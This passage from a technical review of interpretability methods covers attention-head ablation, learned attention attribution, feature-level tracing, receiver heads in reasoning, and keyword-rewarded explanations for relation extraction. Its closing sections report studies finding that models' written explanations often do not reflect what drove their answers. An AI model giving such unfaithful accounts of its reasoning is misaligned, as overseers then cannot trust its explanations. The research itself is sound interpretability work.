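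Other experiments remove whole heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes setting a head's output to zero or replacing it with the head's average output over a dataset. The second method is less likely to produce hidden states that never occur in normal use. The review reports that most of BERT's 144 heads contribute little when tested one at a time. But two heads may be redundant, like the two sentences about Curie's birth, so a head may have contributed to an output even if the model produces the same output without it.

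### Learning which heads to trust

Instead of averaging all the heads, a developer can measure which of them predict the effect of removing text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, gave each head $h$ a coefficient $\theta_h$ and scored a piece of text $s$ as

$$w_s = \sum_h \theta_h \, a_h(s) ,$$

where $a_h(s)$ is the head's total weight on $s$, averaged over the output tokens to be explained. They learned the coefficients in three steps:

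1. They took 2,000 examples and, for each one, removed a random half or so of the input tokens 32 times by blocking all attention to them.
2. They recorded how likely the model was to produce its original output each time.
3. They adjusted the coefficients until the sum of the scores of the remaining text correlated as closely as possible with those results.

In an invented example, one head puts 0.6 of its weight on the sentence about Curie's birth and 0.1 on the sentence about her visit, while another puts 0.1 on the birth and 0.8 on the visit. The plain average is 0.35 for the birth and 0.45 for the visit, so the visit looks more important. If removing each head shows that the first is informative and the second is not, their coefficients might be 2 and 0.1. The weighted sum is then 1.21 for the birth and 0.28 for the visit.

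Real heads differ in a similar way. When Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football match, one head attended to the three distances in the report (27, 21 and 25 yards). Two others attended to text that seemed unrelated. Averaging all the heads gave the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on new examples by removing text. They used Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B for summaries and questions about documents, and a 7B reasoning model to test whether its answers could be attributed to its own written thoughts. The learned scores did better than gradients and about as well as a method that, for every output, removes text many times and fits a separate model to the results. The plain average of the attention weights did very poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. The weights therefore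 contained information about which text affected the output that a heatmap of their average would not have shown.

This is good support for using attention as evidence, provided that a developer first calibrates it against interventions. Calibration took about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as 32 removals for each of 2,000 outputs would take. Once the coefficients are known, scoring an output takes less than half the time of a single run. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task, so an extractor might not need its own calibration, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test relation extraction.

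Removing text at random also handles repeated evidence better than leave-one-out. Suppose an output is 1 if at least one of two birth sentences is present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero. With random removal, the average output is 1 when the first sentence is present and 0.5 when it is absent, because the second sentence is present half the time. Each sentence therefore has an average effect of 0.5. These effects add up to the loss from removing both sentences, but each overstates the loss from removing one sentence alone.

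However, the scores don't show how much the model depended on the text. The training rewards correlation within each example, and correlation ignores scale. If a model has learned from its training data that Curie was born in Warsaw, removing the sentences may barely change its output. The scores would still rank the sentences, and they could be as large as those for a text that the model depends on. A developer should also remove the top sentence and check whether the output changes.

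### Why a head attends where it does

Even a well-chosen heatmap doesn't show why a head put its weight on one word instead of another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The model does attend to the earlier "Sally", but Kamath and colleagues do not consider this a useful explanation, because it doesn't show how the model found that word.

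Their method breaks each hidden state into features, directions that a separately trained network has learned to pick out and that often have a recognisable meaning. If the states at the query and key positions are $\sum_a u_a f_a$ and $\sum_b v_b f_b$, where $u_a$ and $v_b$ are the strengths of the features, the attention score is approximately

$$e = \sum_{a,b} u_a v_b \, \big(f_a^\top W f_b\big) .$$

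Suppose the state at "Warsaw" has a "place name" feature of strength 2, the state at "born" has a "birth" feature of strength 3, and the head's matrix $W$ gives this pair of features a value of 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. A developer can sort the pairs by their contributions to see why the head attended to the word.

For "Sally", one important pair matched a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at both positions. Kamath and colleagues checked this by suppressing the feature at the first "Sally", only where the relevant heads computed their attention. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, perhaps because later heads compensate for those that stop attending. When they froze the weights of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

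Their most relevant example for relation extraction is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads moved attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Strong attention between two words can therefore be evidence for or against a relation, depending on the head.

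Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found an attention head that picks out the city that isn't in the country named in the sentence. They wrote 185 sentences of the form "these five cities are all cities in this country", with one foreign city in each. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. A developer using these weights to find the relation "located in" would probably read the largest one as support, and so put the foreign city in the wrong country.

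A head can also do several unrelated jobs. Another head in the same model links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and connects line breaks. Even if a developer knows what a head does on one task, its attention weights may mean something else on another.

Sometimes the word that receives a high attention weight gives no clue to why. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head that picks out misfits put a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. This is a confirmed case, in a large language model, of the mixing of information between words that makes weights on hidden states hard to interpret.

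These methods explain more than a heatmap, but an expert still has to inspect one case at a time. The sum explains a single score, but softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all positions, so the sum may not show why a head gave little weight to a better word. Luger and colleagues examined four heads closely and could only partly describe two of them.

### Finding the important steps in written reasoning

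For a long answer, a user may care more about which sentence of the reasoning decided the outcome than about individual words. Bogdan and colleagues measured each sentence's effect by resampling. They used ten hard mathematics problems, with one right and one wrong answer to each. For every sentence in these answers, they had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that it wrote a replacement. They then compared the final answers from the two sets, counting only replacements that differed in meaning from the original sentence.

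In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four and got 20, which is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. In its fourteenth sentence, it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and this raised the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, more than any other sentence did. Across the 20 answers, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects than those that did the arithmetic.

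To test whether attention could identify these sentences, Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's weights over whole sentences. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often the same ones. The attention a sentence got from these heads correlated with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling, but only at 0.22. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 answers, so the link seems real, but it leaves most of the ranking of sentences by effect unexplained.

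Some of the disagreement may come from the resampling itself. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the change in later text. The results correlated with those from resampling at only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Resampling captures indirect effects, while blocking attention is meant to measure direct ones, so two reasonable interventions can rank sentences differently.

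A sentence's position also complicates the comparison. A sentence near the end shares attention with many earlier ones, which lowers its score, but it is also close to everything that follows, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues left out the nearest four sentences to reduce the effect of closeness and found no sign that position explained their results.

They also tested whether receiver heads matter by removing them. On 32 problems, the intact model was right 64% of the time. The table shows its accuracy without some of its 1,920 heads.

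| Heads removed | Receiver heads | Other heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 49% | 53% |
| 512 | 28% | 37% |

The difference is clear only when 512 heads are removed, which is more than a quarter of the model's heads. Removing a head also removes everything it adds to the hidden states, so the result suggests that receiver heads are useful, but it can't show that a sentence with a large attention weight decided the answer.

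Attention could still reduce the amount of resampling needed. Resampling every sentence of an average answer takes more than 14,000 continuations, whereas getting the attention weights takes almost no extra computation. A developer could use receiver heads to choose a few sentences and resample only those. But because the correlation is 0.22, this shortlist would miss many important sentences, so it should also include some chosen at random.

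### Rewarding relation keywords

Extractors built on language models often give a written explanation instead of attention weights. *The Answer Lies Within* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents one such extractor, CogRE, which compares a test sentence with an example sentence and decides whether both express the same relation, without being given the relation's name. The prompt instructs the model to summarise each sentence, pick out the phrases that indicate the relation, and write a short explanation before answering yes or no.

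Guo and colleagues then trained the model with a reward for correct answers and another for naming relation keywords. They collected about ten keywords per relation from the model's own explanations of correct answers and from the words in the relation's label. The keyword reward applies only when the answer is correct. For each relation, it is

$$S = \frac{0.4\,H_{\text{ent}} + H_{\text{rel}}}{L/5} ,$$

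where $H_{\text{ent}}$ and $H_{\text{rel}}$ count the keywords about the entities and the relation, and $L$ is the length of the explanation in words. An explanation of 50 words with one entity keyword and three relation keywords scores 0.34. Cutting it to 25 words without losing a keyword doubles the score.

The first number in the table is the F1 score for extraction. The second is a human rating of 40 explanations, out of 120 points. Raters gave one point for each good summary and one for a comparison that fitted the dataset's labels.

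| Method | Phi-4, TACRED | Phi-4, New York Times | Qwen2.5-14B, TACRED | Qwen2.5-14B, New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reasoning prompt | 10.4 / not rated | 13.6 / not rated | 9.7 / not rated | 17.6 / not rated |
| CogRE prompt | 31.1 / 89 | 17.3 / 69 | 28.8 / 85 | 24.7 / 59 |
| Trained for accuracy | 34.4 / 93 | 41.0 / 87 | 32.2 / 87 | 27.7 / 58 |
| Trained for accuracy and keywords | 37.3 / 111 | 45.0 / 99 | 32.6 / 104 | 48.1 / 91 |

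The best earlier system, which combines rules with a small neural network, scored 24.5 on TACRED and 16.8 on the New York Times data. The keyword reward helped most with Qwen on the New York Times data, where training for accuracy alone had done little. Its gains on TACRED were much smaller. The TACRED recall figures are consistent with a test set of only 82 positive examples, so the rise from 32.2 to 32.6 is too small to be meaningful.

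The ratings improved in all four settings, by up to 54%. For Phi-4 on TACRED, Guo and colleagues also report that the keyword reward brought explanations closer to the human labels in 15 of 40 cases (37.5%). For a relation between a person and a school, for example, the trained model wrote "enroll" and "attend" where the untrained one wrote "associated". But the training rewarded the model for using such words, some of which come from the label itself. The ratings show that the training made explanations more specific and more plausible, but not that the named words determined the answer.

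Guo and colleagues want to correct several kinds of error, including one they call "attention misalignment". In their example, a model compares the relations in two sentences, one giving another name for a person and the other giving a former name of the company Arcandor. The model wrongly answered that the relations were the same because both sentences contain "known as". Guo and colleagues diagnosed the problem from the model's written explanation, without looking at attention weights, so "attention" here means what the explanation emphasises. They note that they did not study the model's internal mechanisms.

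The model may have focused on the right words in this example. "Known as" does express an alternative name, but the answer counts as wrong because the dataset reserves this relation for people. The model never received the relation's name, so its input gave little indication of that restriction. A heatmap with most of its weight on "known as" could be an accurate explanation of the error.

### Testing a written reason

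CogRE's reasoning affects its answers. When Guo and colleagues removed the explanation step from the prompt, Phi-4's F1 on TACRED fell from 31.1 to 9.8. But this is an average over many answers from two prompts. In any single case, the entity names might have determined the answer "yes" before the model wrote the usual keywords.

*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) varied whether the prompt showed the final answer and found that performance depended much more on seeing the answer than on the reasoning steps. Models could write coherent reasoning towards an answer they had been given, but they were poor at working out the answer from the reasoning alone. The study used one set of reasoning problems, so the effect could be smaller in relation extraction, where the evidence is often a single phrase.

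A more direct check is to compare the input words behind an answer with those behind its explanation. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) did this for more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from two small Llama models, which wrote five explanations after each answer. On one dataset of commonsense questions, LIME's rankings of input words for the answer and for the explanation had an average correlation of only 0.18 in the 8B model. The best of the five explanations averaged 0.32 and the worst 0.05. Integrated gradients gave a higher average of 0.42. The LIME average was almost the same for right and wrong answers, so a correct answer does not indicate that the explanation relied on the same input words.

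Training the models to prefer explanations with higher correlations improved the match, and the improvement carried over to other datasets. It did not carry over between LIME and integrated gradients, so part of the gain was specific to the score used in training, as with extractors trained to match marked words. The correlation is also an imperfect test of faithfulness, because a good explanation may need input words that had no role in the answer, and an explanation that uses the right words may still misdescribe their role.

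In relation extraction, a developer can test whether a model's label depends on its written reason by changing the reason. Suppose a model reads that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, writes "The text reports her birth there", and outputs "born in". The developer could change the sentence to "The text reports her visit there" and let the model continue. If it still outputs "born in", the label did not depend on that sentence, though the model may have taken the relation directly from the source text. Blocking attention from the label to the source would prevent this, as long as no other written text repeats the evidence. A sentence written by the developer may be unusual input for the model, so it is better to use one the model wrote in another run, as Bogdan and colleagues did.

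The developer can separately test where the answer came from by changing "was born in" to "visited". If the model still writes that the text reports a birth, the written reason is false and the names are a likely source of the answer. If both the reason and the label change, the model used the verb in this sentence. The developer can then keep "was born in" and replace the names with unfamiliar ones to find out whether the verb is enough without the original names.
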